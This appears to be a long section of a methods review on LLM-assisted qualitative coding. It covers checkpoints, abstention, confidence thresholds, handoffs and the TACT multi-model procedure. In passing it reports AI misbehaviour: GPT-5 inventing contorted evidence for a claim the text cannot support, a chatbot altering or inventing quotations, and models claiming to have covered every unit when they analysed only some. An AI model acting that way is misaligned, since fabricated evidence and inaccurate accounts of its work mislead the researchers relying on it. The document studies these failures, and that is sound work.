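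### Where a checkpoint does most good

Errors in early stages can affect every later stage. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated system for systematic reviews, calculates that if each of ten stages is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The paper adds that this greatly overstates the problem, because people correct some errors and many others don't affect later stages. In the home-care study, a single miscoded remark would do little harm, but a faulty definition of record-keeping could distort the findings.

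The codebook is therefore usually the best place for a checkpoint. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same interviews from one organisation and asked each to write codebooks for six topics. The average length ranged from 15 codes for GPT-4.1 to 25 for DeepSeek v4-pro. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had five codes, including one for protected time and recovery. GPT-4.1 had three, none specifically about recovery. A researcher using GPT-4.1's codebook could easily miss that employees had no time to recover, however well the model applied the codes.

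Checking the coding afterwards wouldn't reveal this. Tamme and colleagues had each model apply its own codebook three times, and each model's runs agreed fairly well, with average alphas between 0.76 and 0.92. Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the differences between the codebooks may be due to chance. That would still be a problem for someone who plans to use the first codebook a model produces.

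It also helps to try the codebook on a sample before approving it. In *TACT* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues approved 80 codes and coded all their data before finding that models disagreed too much on 34 of the codes. They had to cut the list to 72 and run the coding again.

Early themes are also worth checking. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, had a small model, Mistral 7B, draft its first themes from 12 randomly chosen codes. The model then took the other codes one by one, assigned each to an existing theme if possible, and drafted new themes only when enough codes were left over. It produced fewer and broader themes than the human analysis. The procedure may partly explain this, since a broad early theme can absorb codes that would otherwise have formed their own theme. A researcher who reviewed the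 first few themes could have split the broad ones before the model assigned more codes to them.

### What checkpoints cost

At the average speeds that Bai and Finkelstein measured, Opus would need a little under an hour to take 17 transcripts through every stage. The reviewer's time matters much more, and how much she needs depends on what she has to review. Suppose the home-care researcher has 300 transcripts with 20 coded passages each, and needs a minute to check a passage in context. She would need an hour to review a 20-code codebook with three example passages per code, five hours to check a random sample of 300 coded passages, and a hundred hours to approve all 6,000. Reviewing the codebook would probably prevent more damage than approving every passage, and would take a hundredth of the time.

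Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, propose that a human review the model's output after every step, first the codes, then the initial themes and then the final groupings. In their example, which used interviews with software engineers, the researchers used the first review to merge duplicate codes, reword vague ones and discard those that oversimplified what people had said. This work is useful, but they don't report how long it took. It is also uncertain whether each extra review makes the findings more accurate. *meta-pipe* requires human approval at five points and treats their effect on accuracy as an open question.

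Splitting an analysis into stages can also lose context. Jeldtoft and Yousef divided their interviews into segments of two questions and answers, because shorter segments risked losing the meaning and longer ones seemed to make the model's output less stable. They didn't test this systematically, and stronger models can handle much longer passages. But any division can separate a remark like "It's fine" from the complaint that explains it. The 25 software engineering researchers who discussed Ornelas and colleagues' plan at a workshop also named loss of context as a risk.

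The reviewer can also lose context if she sees only the codes and a few quotations, and the model's version may already have influenced her reading. She can reduce both risks by reading some complete transcripts before she sees any output, and by opening the full interview whenever a passage is important to the findings. This slows the staged design, but otherwise she may approve every stage without knowing the interviews well enough to notice what is missing.

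## Letting the model decline to answer

A researcher who can't approve every coded passage needs a way to find those that most need her attention. One option is to let the model abstain, leaving a case to a person instead of giving a code or an answer. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh recommend allowing this at each stage of an analysis, and ran an experiment on what happens without it.

### Asking for evidence that isn't there

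Sanaei and Rajabzadeh gave GPT-5 a letter by Ali ibn Abi Talib and asked for evidence that it advocates bicameralism (a legislature with two chambers). The letter contains no such evidence, so the correct response is to decline. The prompts asked for either 1 to 10 or 0 to 10 pieces of evidence, with or without the added sentence "Or, you can say: 'There is no evidence for that!'" The researchers ran each of the four versions 50 times and counted the items GPT-5 returned.

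| Items requested | Option to decline | Average number returned | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1–10 | No | 7.36 | 0.96 |
| 0–10 | No | 5.26 | 1.85 |
| 1–10 | Yes | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| 0–10 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the model could decline, 99 of the 100 runs returned nothing. The remaining run returned eight items, which accounts for the whole average of 0.16. Every item that Sanaei and Rajabzadeh looked at was irrelevant and came with a contorted argument that it supported bicameralism. They report the same behaviour in four leading models. In some cases the model's visible reasoning treated the task as impossible or anachronistic, but the model supplied evidence anyway.

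Sanaei and Rajabzadeh conclude that models give priority to numerical limits. This fits the prompts that asked for at least one item, but allowing an empty list wasn't enough in the other prompts. The rest of the request probably matters more. Asking a model to produce evidence implies that there is some, and allowing zero items only changes how short the list may be. The extra sentence makes "no evidence" a proper answer and supplies the words for it. It may also have hinted that the evidence might not exist. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

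In the home-care study, asking for "one to three signs of resignation" in each interview would probably lead the model to report signs of resignation in contented workers too. The researcher should drop the minimum and tell the model to write "no evidence" if it finds none.

The experiment lacks an important control because it never asked the model for evidence that the text contained. A model that declined every request would have got a perfect score, so we can't tell whether the extra sentence also makes the model decline when the evidence is there. The same letter could have supplied a control, since it tells the governor to hold public hearings and the model should find evidence of those with or without the option to decline. Consent in lawmaking would be a harder test, because GPT-5 scored it only 3 and 2 out of 10 in the two staged analyses of the letter. Evidence in interviews is often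 weak in this way, and seldom as clearly absent as evidence of a second chamber in the seventh century.

### Four reasons to decline

A model that only answers "unsure" leaves the researcher with little to go on, because what she should do next depends on the reason.

| Reason | Example from the home-care study | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | A worker never mentions where she writes her notes | Record the absence, and read a sample of these interviews for anything the model missed |
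| No fitting code | A worker uses the tablet to ask colleagues for advice, which the codebook doesn't cover | Read all such passages together, then add a code, widen a definition or decide to leave them out |
| Faulty data | A transcript breaks off halfway, or attributes the interviewer's words to the worker | Repair or exclude it, and check whether the faults mostly affect one group of workers |
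| Uncertainty between readings | "It's fine. You get used to it." | Read the whole interview, get a second independent reading, and keep both readings if both are reasonable |

"No evidence" can be a finding, as with the letter's lack of any rule for amending its norms. But when the answer is wrong, researchers may never look for the material the model missed, so they need to check some of the interviews where it gave this answer, even if its answers seem sensible.

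Researchers can easily give the model a separate label for each reason to decline, as Choudhuri and colleagues did for faulty data and for content that no code covered. A confidence score can't replace these labels. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a test in which confidence was higher for correct answers than for everything else, but barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from a low score on a home-care passage whether to correct the code or accept that no code fits.

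A catch-all label may not pick out the hardest cases well. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two model coders mark codes as present, absent or "undecidable" in material from education, law, sociology and medicine. The average F1 was 0.68 overall and 0.60 on the cases that either coder marked undecidable or that the two coded differently. That gap is small for a label meant to show where people are needed. However, the coders ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the lower figure mixes abstentions with ordinary disagreements.

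### Ambiguous texts and mistaken models

Uncertainty between readings can come from the model or from the text. If a model can't tell whether "I do my notes in the car" is about record-keeping, a person can correct it, and a better model would not need the correction. If two careful readers who know the whole interview still disagree about "It's fine", choosing one reading removes their disagreement from the data and makes the finding look more certain than it is. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar distinction for question answering, between uncertainty in the data and the limits of a particular model.

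Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide the best evidence on how often models and humans find the same texts difficult, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, without discussing difficult cases, and thirteen models applied the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the models matched a human coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two humans agreed with each other, and on 66% where those two differed. The models also disagreed with each other far more on the texts that divided the humans.

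Some of this ambiguity came from the coding rules rather than the texts. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added instructions for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with the humans. Two small older models did worse with the longer codebook. When a model abstains on many passages for the same code, the researcher should check the code's definition before settling the passages one by one.

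Nakamura and colleagues warn against forcing the texts that remain unclear into a category, for example by coding them all as "no". They suggest reporting a range instead. Suppose 60 of 200 workers are clearly resigned, 110 clearly aren't, and 30 could be either. The share of resigned workers is then between 30% (60 of 200) and 45% (90 of 200). Coding the unclear cases as "no" would give only the lowest possible value, 30%.

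Disagreement is an imperfect sign of ambiguity, because people also disagree when one of them is careless, and models can agree because they share a misreading. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend that a person examine a random subset of the texts and judge whether more than one code is defensible. Researchers can use these judgments to correct an estimate of ambiguity based on disagreement between models.

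### Whether models abstain when they should

Researchers have mostly tested abstention on factual questions and practical tasks. AbstentionBench (2025) is a widely used collection of such questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists its six kinds of unanswerable question: questions that omit necessary information, have no known answer, contain a false premise, are subjective, are ambiguous, or have an answer that has changed since the model was trained. The request for evidence of bicameralism is closest to a question with a false premise. AbstentionBench also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining everything. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench's results show that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining.

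*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. An automated pipeline generated 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete the first task in each pair and decline the second, which has a single change that makes going ahead wrong. An agent passes only if it does both, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, a control that the bicameralism experiment lacks. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 document, but in the second version the official registry gives the year as 2025.

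The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, where the models passed an average of 28% of pairs, and missing tools were the easiest, at 67%. The difficulty was often in stopping rather than in detecting the problem. In 74% of the failures where a problem emerged only during the work, the relevant information was already in a tool's output and the agent went ahead anyway.

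More capable models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at it by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at declining them. All of these companies have released stronger models since, and tasks like cancelling a flight are very different from coding an interview. But the weakness with conflicting evidence is a concern for qualitative research, because people often contradict themselves. A worker may call the tablets fine and complain about them ten minutes later, and a model that hides the contradiction could remove the most interesting part of the interview.

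### Coverage and remaining error

A researcher can ask the model for a confidence score with every code and set a threshold, instead of letting the model decide when to abstain. Codes that score at or above the threshold stand, and people review the rest. Coverage is the share of items that keep the model's code, and remaining error is the share of those codes that are wrong.

Suppose a model codes 1,000 excerpts and makes 150 errors. With one threshold, it passes 200 excerpts to people, and these contain 86 of the errors. That leaves 64 errors in the other 800 excerpts, or 8%. With a stricter threshold, it passes 400 excerpts containing 120 of the errors. At two minutes per excerpt, the options compare as follows:

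| How people get their excerpts | Excerpts reviewed | Errors among them | Coverage | Remaining error | Review time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 200 | about 30 | 80% | 15% | 6 h 40 min |
| Confidence threshold | 200 | 86 | 80% | 8% | 6 h 40 min |
| Stricter threshold | 400 | 120 | 60% | 5% | 13 h 20 min |

With the confidence scores, reviewers see nearly three times as many errors in the same time. The stricter threshold doubles the work but adds only 34 errors to the 86 found at the first. Reviewers spend a little under five minutes per error at the first threshold, and almost twelve minutes on each additional one. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on the finding. An error rate of 8% may be fine for counting common complaints, but not for a claim about six workers. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see.

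In a real study, the researcher doesn't know how many errors remain, but she can estimate the rate by checking a random sample of the codes she would otherwise accept. If she checks 100 and finds 8 errors, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 15%. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a larger audit of this kind. Three researchers, who didn't know which model had produced the codes, coded a random 20% of the items at every level of review, including those the system had accepted automatically.

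### How well confidence finds the errors

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the codes it gives with 90% confidence are right. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested this on 18 tasks, such as identifying emotions, political positions and forms of persuasion. They asked 19 language models for a confidence score with each label. They also tested Jev, a "decision model" that can't write text and only returns a choice from a fixed list with probabilities. These are the results for labels with at least 90% confidence, as medians over the 15 main tasks:

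| Model | Share of items at this confidence | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| Jev | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 64% |

A threshold of 0.9 therefore has very different effects depending on the model. With Fable 5.1, people would have to review about four fifths of the items but could mostly rely on the remaining labels. With Luna, they would review few items, but more than a third of the accepted labels would be wrong.

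Uncertain items can also go to a stronger model instead of a person. Using Jev's labels when its confidence was at least 80% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's for the rest gave a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. This saving is useful for labelling millions of social media posts, but it hardly matters in an interview study. At the prices Ibrahim and Zaki paid, labelling 6,000 passages as short as theirs with Fable 5.1, the most expensive model they tested, would cost about $47, which is less than a few hours of a reviewer's time.

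Results are similarly uneven with a real qualitative codebook. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human coders 17% of the time when its reported confidence was lowest and 83% of the time when it was 0.9 or above. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreement was nearly flat between 0.5 and 0.9, so a threshold in that range would do little to filter out disagreements. GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9, so requiring more than 0.9 would have sent all its codes to people for review.

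Earlier work also found confidence to be a fairly weak signal of accuracy for long, specialised texts. In *Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding*, Zhao and Liu (2025) used court cases, partisan news articles and clinical transcripts. Confidence correlated positively with accuracy in only two of the three domains, with correlations ranging from 0.10 to 0.43. Disagreement between models was a more consistent warning sign, but its correlations with accuracy were only −0.18 to −0.27.

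### Errors made with high confidence

With a confidence threshold, people review only the items on which the model's confidence is low, so they miss any errors it makes with high confidence. Ibrahim and Zaki found an extreme case in a task on empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and was wrong on 62% of those. In 1,000 such items, it would make about 630 errors. A threshold of 0.9 would send 220 items to reviewers, and these would contain roughly 150 of the errors, hardly more than a random selection of the same size. The other 480 or so would go unreviewed.

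The cause may be in the instructions. None of the 19 language models beat random guessing on this task, based on F1 averaged over the categories. A much older and smaller model trained on human-labelled examples did more than twice as well. The human labels evidently followed a pattern that the written categories didn't convey. A model that misunderstands a code can apply the wrong meaning consistently and with high confidence, because the case is clear under its reading of the definition. If the home-care researcher's model takes "It's fine" as satisfaction, it is unlikely to flag the remark. Running it again may not help, since repeated runs can share an error.

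It is hard to predict where this will happen. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev's confidence to be least reliable on a task about features of Indian English, but Jev was the best calibrated model on that task. They recommend testing confidence on a small hand-labelled sample for every concept a study measures. In the home-care study, then, good results for "record-keeping after visits" wouldn't justify using the same threshold for "resignation".

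Such a sample may show that some codes are unsuitable for thresholds. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues had an education expert compare human and model coding without knowing which was which. The expert preferred each about equally often overall, but clearly favoured the human coders for 15 codes, mostly because the code depended on a teaching purpose that the message implied but didn't state. For "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to students' levels), the expert endorsed 86% of the humans' disputed uses and 27% of the models'. The researchers would leave these 15 codes to people and use confidence thresholds for 16 others. The exact lists are tentative because they come from one expert and often from fewer than 20 disputed cases per code.

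*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* likewise proposes setting the amount of review by theme, with systematic checks for themes the models had coded poorly, such as physical safety and discrimination. Reviewing every use of a weak code catches wrong uses whatever confidence the model reports, but it misses passages where the model should have applied the code and didn't. To find those, the researcher has to read some of the passages the model left uncoded.

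## Handing work between models and researchers

A handoff is the transfer of work between a model and a person, or between two models, along with the evidence the receiver needs to check it. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh want every stage of an analysis to end with a "documented handoff" and output in a fixed form, but they don't specify what the document should contain.

### What a handoff must carry

Suppose a model is coding the home-care interviews for "record-keeping after visits" and reaches the worker who dictates her notes at the client's door. A useful handoff to the researcher would have five parts:

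| Part | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a fixed form | Interview 14, passage 9: the code applies | The researcher can't sort or compare the results |
| The passages behind it | The worker's exact words, the interviewer's question and a link to the transcript | She has to trust a paraphrase |
| A rationale | The care tasks are over, so the visit has ended | She can't tell a misread passage from a misread rule |
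| Unresolved conflicts | A second model rejected the code because the client is still talking | The disagreement disappears and the code looks settled |
| Who decides next | The researcher, before any model codes the other transcripts | The next model settles the question by default |

The last two parts are easy to leave out, because a finished spreadsheet has no obvious place for them.

A handoff can also include too much information. If a second coder sees the first coder's answer, their agreement means less. A researcher who reads the model's codes before the interviews may start to interpret the interviews in terms of those codes. A good design therefore also specifies what each recipient should not see yet.

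A researcher can also hand work to the model. For *RAELM* (2026), a study of a method for designing software architectures, the first author coded fourteen interviews and then had Claude Opus 5 cross-check the coding. Every finding can be traced to a verbatim extract and a participant. Each extract is also labeled by stance, which makes evidence against the method easier to find. Of the 1,057 evaluative extracts, 41% were critical. When the researcher codes first, the model can't influence the first reading, but a person still has to code everything.

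### TACT, stage by stage

Choudhuri and colleagues specify their handoffs in unusual detail. Their procedure, TACT (Traceable AI Council for Thematic analysis), gives the same tasks to three models from different companies, which in their test were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Stage | Models | Programs | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | – | Remove identifying details, number each unit of text, draw two random samples | Decide which companies may receive the data, write the research questions, fix thresholds |
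| 1. Discovery | Three models separately read everything and propose codes with quotations | Check that every quotation exists and that no unit is missing | – |
| 2. Merging | One model proposes which codes to combine, and why | Calculate how much the codes overlap; drop and list those with little support | – |
| 3. Approval | – | – | Code the first sample before seeing any output, then revise and approve the codebook |
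| 4. Coding | Three models separately apply the codebook, writing a rationale before each code | – | – |
| 5. Comparison | – | Take a majority vote and measure agreement | Code the second sample without seeing the results, then compare; review flagged units and some rationales |

During preparation, before they have any results, researchers set the thresholds a code must meet. The defaults are support from at least three respondents and a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.7 among the three models. Setting the thresholds this early makes it harder to lower them later.

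**Discovery.** The models look for what respondents say, the assumptions behind it, and places where an answer departs from the respondent's overall stance. Each code comes with a definition, rules, examples and quotations from at least three units. The model has to label units that fit no code as having none, so a program can check that it accounted for every unit. This check is useful because a model can report the right number of units after analysing only some of them.

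To merge codes, the program first lists the units that each pair has in common. A "reconciler" model uses this list, the definitions and the quotations to write a merge plan with a reason for each group. Similar wording isn't enough reason to merge codes, because codes that sound alike can stand for opposite positions. In the home-care study, a merged code called "notes in the car" could combine workers who write notes there because they enjoy the quiet with workers who have no time to write them anywhere else. The plan records the original codes in each merged code, so the researcher can separate them again.

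**Approval.** Before looking at the candidate codes, researchers develop their own from a random 10% of the units, with a minimum of 50 and a maximum of 150. They then compare the two sets, because they can't tell from the models' list alone what is missing from it, and can rerun discovery if the models missed something. In the test, two researchers coded 50 discussion threads this way and found nothing that the models had missed. But a sample of 50 can easily miss rare patterns. A pattern that occurs in 2% of threads has a 36% chance of being absent from all 50 (0.98⁵⁰).

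**Coding and comparison.** A code enters the dataset if at least two of the three models assign it. If the models apply a code too inconsistently, it goes back to the researchers with the disputed units, and they can redefine it, drop it or keep it for a stated reason. In the test, 34 of the 80 codes came back, even though the researchers had just reviewed every code against its evidence. After the recoding, they kept all 72 codes in the shortened codebook regardless of their new consistency scores, so some may still have been below the threshold.

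Choudhuri and colleagues slightly overstate the researchers' role when they say that researchers retain every interpretive decision in TACT. A model that looks for the assumptions behind an answer is making latent readings, and it selects which of them to propose. In the test, the three models proposed 298 codes, which the reconciler reduced to 80 before the researchers saw any. The researchers could change anything, but they were editing a list that the models had written.

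### Critics and uncertainty scores

The procedure described so far is TACT-Lite. TACT-Full adds critics, which are models from another company that object to the proposed codes, the merge plan and the coding. Critics can't edit the work, so the model that did it accepts or rejects each objection and gives a reason. The researchers receive the log of objections to the codes and the merge plan.

In the test, the critics raised 133 objections to the proposed codes, mostly about weak or miscounted evidence and codes that should be merged or split. The models fully accepted 97, partly accepted 23 and rejected 13. This could mean that the objections were good or that the models accepted them too readily.

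TACT-Full also uses Jev, the decision model that Ibrahim and Zaki tested, to estimate how likely each code is to apply to each unit. The coding models see only codes with a probability of at least 0.10. This screening seems safe, since it retained 99% of the codes that had won a majority without it. After the vote, researchers review any winning code that Jev gave a probability below 0.25.

The researchers reviewed every code flagged this way, but Choudhuri and colleagues don't report how many there were or how many were wrong, so the test provides no evidence that the scores find errors. The scores also can't flag a code that the models failed to assign, because researchers review only codes that won the vote.

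Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for critics in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*. They had GPT-4o apply six codes to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation evaluated software projects. The model did well on a test set, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 1.00. But when a researcher audited 60 uses of each code from the full collection, between 8% and 54% were wrong, depending on the code. The team then gave a second GPT-4o call the email, the code's definition and the first call's rationale, and asked it to confirm or veto the code. F1 rose by between 0.04 and 0.25. The two worst codes improved from 0.52 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.79.

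Much of this improvement probably depended on the audit. It had found that the typical errors were ignoring a definition's exclusions and mistaking a debate about a criterion for a judgment based on it. The critic's instructions described both errors. The critic still made mistakes, sometimes vetoing a code because one reason for it was bad, even though another was good. It also reviewed only the codes that the first call had assigned, so it couldn't add missing ones.

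Having one model check another's codes can make the coding worse. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini code online maths tutoring and then check their own codes or each other's. Checking their own codes nearly doubled the average kappa with the reference coding. Checking each other's raised it by 37% on average, but some pairings reduced it. The reference coding favours Gemini, because any code on which Gemini and one of the researchers agreed counted as correct. A team that wants one model to check another should test that pair on the team's own codes.

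Critics can also rewrite the analysis. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026), three critics refine the same codes from a theory-driven, a data-driven and an applied perspective, and a researcher can then choose the version she prefers. This gives her less control than TACT's log of separate objections does, because she has to choose a whole version even if she agrees with the first critic about one code and the second about another.

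### The test on 256 Stack Overflow threads

Choudhuri and colleagues tested TACT on threads from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Zhang and colleagues had coded the threads by hand in 2023 to study how developers use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Of the 256 threads still online, Choudhuri's team used 64 to develop the codebook and compared results on the other 192. For a baseline, they asked GPT-5.6 to write a codebook and code all the threads by itself, much as a team might do in a chat window.

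| | TACT-Lite | TACT-Full | GPT-5.6 alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues' labels found, of 182 | 127 | 130 | 113 |
| Precision | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Median alpha among the three models | 0.77 | 0.87 | – |
| Kappa with the researchers on 50 held-out threads | 0.79 | 0.85 | – |
| Cost of model calls per 100 threads | $13.77 | $33.59 | – |

TACT found 14 to 17 more labels than GPT-5.6 did alone. This modest gain may not come from using three models, because GPT-5.6 used its own codebook, while TACT's coders used one that two researchers had approved and then revised after a full trial. A fairer test of the council would have given GPT-5.6 the same final codebook, but Choudhuri and colleagues report no such test.

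TACT often drew finer distinctions than Zhang and colleagues, for example by separating company networks that block Copilot from other problems with integration. A TACT code that corresponded to a neighbouring category counted as an error, so an F1 of 0.72 doesn't mean that 28% of the codes were wrong.

The critics and screening in TACT-Full raised the models' agreement with each other by 0.10, but F1 by only 0.01. Models are likely to agree more when they choose from a shorter list of codes and respond to each other's objections. The rise in agreement with the researchers' own coding, from 0.79 to 0.85, is more encouraging, but the two researchers had designed TACT and approved the codebook, so they probably understood the codes much as the procedure was meant to apply them.

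The whole run cost $35.26 for TACT-Lite and $86.00 for TACT-Full, but these figures seem to exclude the first round of coding. They include 33 coding calls for TACT-Lite, just enough for three models to go through 256 threads once in batches of 25. Another round would add about $7 for TACT-Lite or $25 for TACT-Full.

The researchers' time almost certainly cost more, but Choudhuri and colleagues don't report it. Two people each coded 100 threads by hand (39% of the collection) and reviewed 167 candidate codes across the two versions. If a thread takes five minutes and a candidate code three, the work comes to about 33 hours between them, before any discussion or revision.

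Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that TACT may add little if two researchers could code the data within a week. TACT becomes more attractive as the dataset grows. With 2,580 responses, the two samples would contain about 408 of them, or 16%.

This work gives a team a small improvement in F1 and a detailed record of how the analysis came about. The record is probably more valuable, because a researcher who doubts a code can see which model proposed it, the evidence that model cited, what the reconciler merged into it and why the team kept it, whereas the single chat would give her only the answer.

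### Why a life history would be harder

Zhang and colleagues recorded an item only if a post stated it explicitly. Their categories include what developers use Copilot for and which problems they run into. On Pi and colleagues' scale, these are mostly categorical claims (M2) in a static map. Some threads require technical knowledge, but few depend on irony or on what the writer left unsaid. People who post on Stack Overflow want strangers to understand their problem, and other users ask for clarification if a post is unclear.

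In a life-history interview, someone recounts a large part of their life, often to a stranger. Their meaning can depend on the order in which they tell it, a subject they avoid, or a remark from an hour earlier. On Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's items, such an interview could score highest for both ambiguity and outside context, while the threads would score 0 for ambiguity and perhaps 2 for context.

The hour-long interviews that Pechilis and colleagues studied are closer to life histories than the threads are. GPT-4o missed much of what the Ugandan women said, but it was a much weaker model than the ones in TACT, so neither study shows how TACT would perform on such interviews. Splitting a life history into units and voting on each one could also lose meaning that emerges only from the whole.

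### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose three coders are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right about 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it will still be right only 70% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item, and estimated the number of independent votes with a standard formula:

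effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By the same formula, three models would be worth about 1.7 votes.

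This result is a good reason not to treat models from three companies as three independent coders, although the study's models are older than TACT's and judging pairs of sentences is a different task from qualitative coding. Many of the items also divided the 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings.

Liu and colleagues found something similar with real qualitative codes. Human coders had also assigned a code to a teacher's message 31% of the time when three of the five models assigned it, and 63% of the time when all five did. A code that only models assigned isn't necessarily wrong, since the study's blinded expert often preferred the models' coding. But 32% of the codes that people assigned were not assigned by any model, so no voting rule could have recovered them.

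Having the models discuss their disagreements doesn't reliably help. Borchers (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, reports that in most conditions a single model did as well as or better than several models that reached a consensus through discussion. Kim and Mitchell had pairs of models debate their differences and then recode the data. The recoding tended to be more accurate when more of the debates had ended without agreement, perhaps because arguments about borderline cases show a code's limits. These effects were small and came from a weak model, but they are consistent with the idea that a handoff should preserve disagreements. If two models disagree about the worker at the client's door, their reasons could help the researcher improve the definition.

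An earlier study using TACT-Lite, *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), relied more heavily on agreement between models. It analysed answers from 860 Microsoft developers about where they did and didn't want AI to help. Two researchers reviewed every theme against the responses behind it before coding began, and later spot-checked the results. The paper doesn't describe researchers coding a sample before seeing the models' themes, or comparing the final codes with independent human coding.

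The alphas were very high, between 0.81 and 0.97, but the team had refined, merged or excluded themes that fell below the threshold. The scores also provide little evidence of whether the remaining themes were right. The two human samples in the later procedure address this weakness.

The earlier study did include a simple and useful handoff. The models received each answer together with the same person's answer to the opposite question. One developer wanted AI to help with "Everything", but had written "Communicating with coworkers" when asked what it should stay out of. A model given only the first answer would have miscoded it.

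### What a quotation check cannot show

TACT's program traced all 1,405 quotations in the test to their threads. Such checks are worthwhile because models have misquoted data. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot altered or invented over half of the quotations it supplied. A reply, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), describes a step-by-step analysis of one of the same datasets. Every quotation in that analysis came from the data, although the model had shortened one with an ellipsis. This suggests that the workflow caused much of the problem.

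The program that checks quotations can also be wrong. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a check that flagged 17 quotations, 14 of which were verbatim. The program had failed to match those 14 because of things like doubled quotation marks in the data files. The drafting model had altered the other three by tidying a space and smoothing a phrase.

Even a perfect quotation check shows only that the words are in the data. If a model cites "It's fine. You get used to it" as evidence that a worker is satisfied, the quotation passes. A list of ten quoted passages also passes, even if only three of them support the code.

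The check also cannot detect relevant passages that the model never quoted. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), two versions of GPT-4o selected excerpts from the same material as human analysts. Forty-four percent of the analysts' excerpts appeared in neither version's selection. The models' own excerpts averaged about 20 words and included very little of what the interviewer had said. They could all have been word-perfect despite these omissions. To find such omissions, someone has to select passages independently and compare them with the model's, which is another reason for researchers to code a sample first.

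Totals can hide omissions too. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) compares a model's coding of interviews with an earlier human analysis. The model found one code in 21 transcripts and another in 15, while the original codebook listed 22 and 15. But the model had only 23 of the 30 transcripts, so matching totals don't mean it coded the same interviews in the same way. QualAnalyzer keeps a separate record for every transcript, with the model's decision and the quoted passages, so researchers can look up where the readings differ.

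A full evidence trail should also record the steps between the quotations and the findings. The system in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) links each theme to its source text, and TACT adds the merge plan and the researchers' review log. But a model's rationale is the weakest part of any trail. Experts rated the justifications from Jeldtoft and Yousef's small model higher than those of human annotators, although the model covered the material only about as well as the annotators did. A model can write a persuasive justification for a bad code, so the researcher should read the passage before the rationale.

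### A system that learns from corrections

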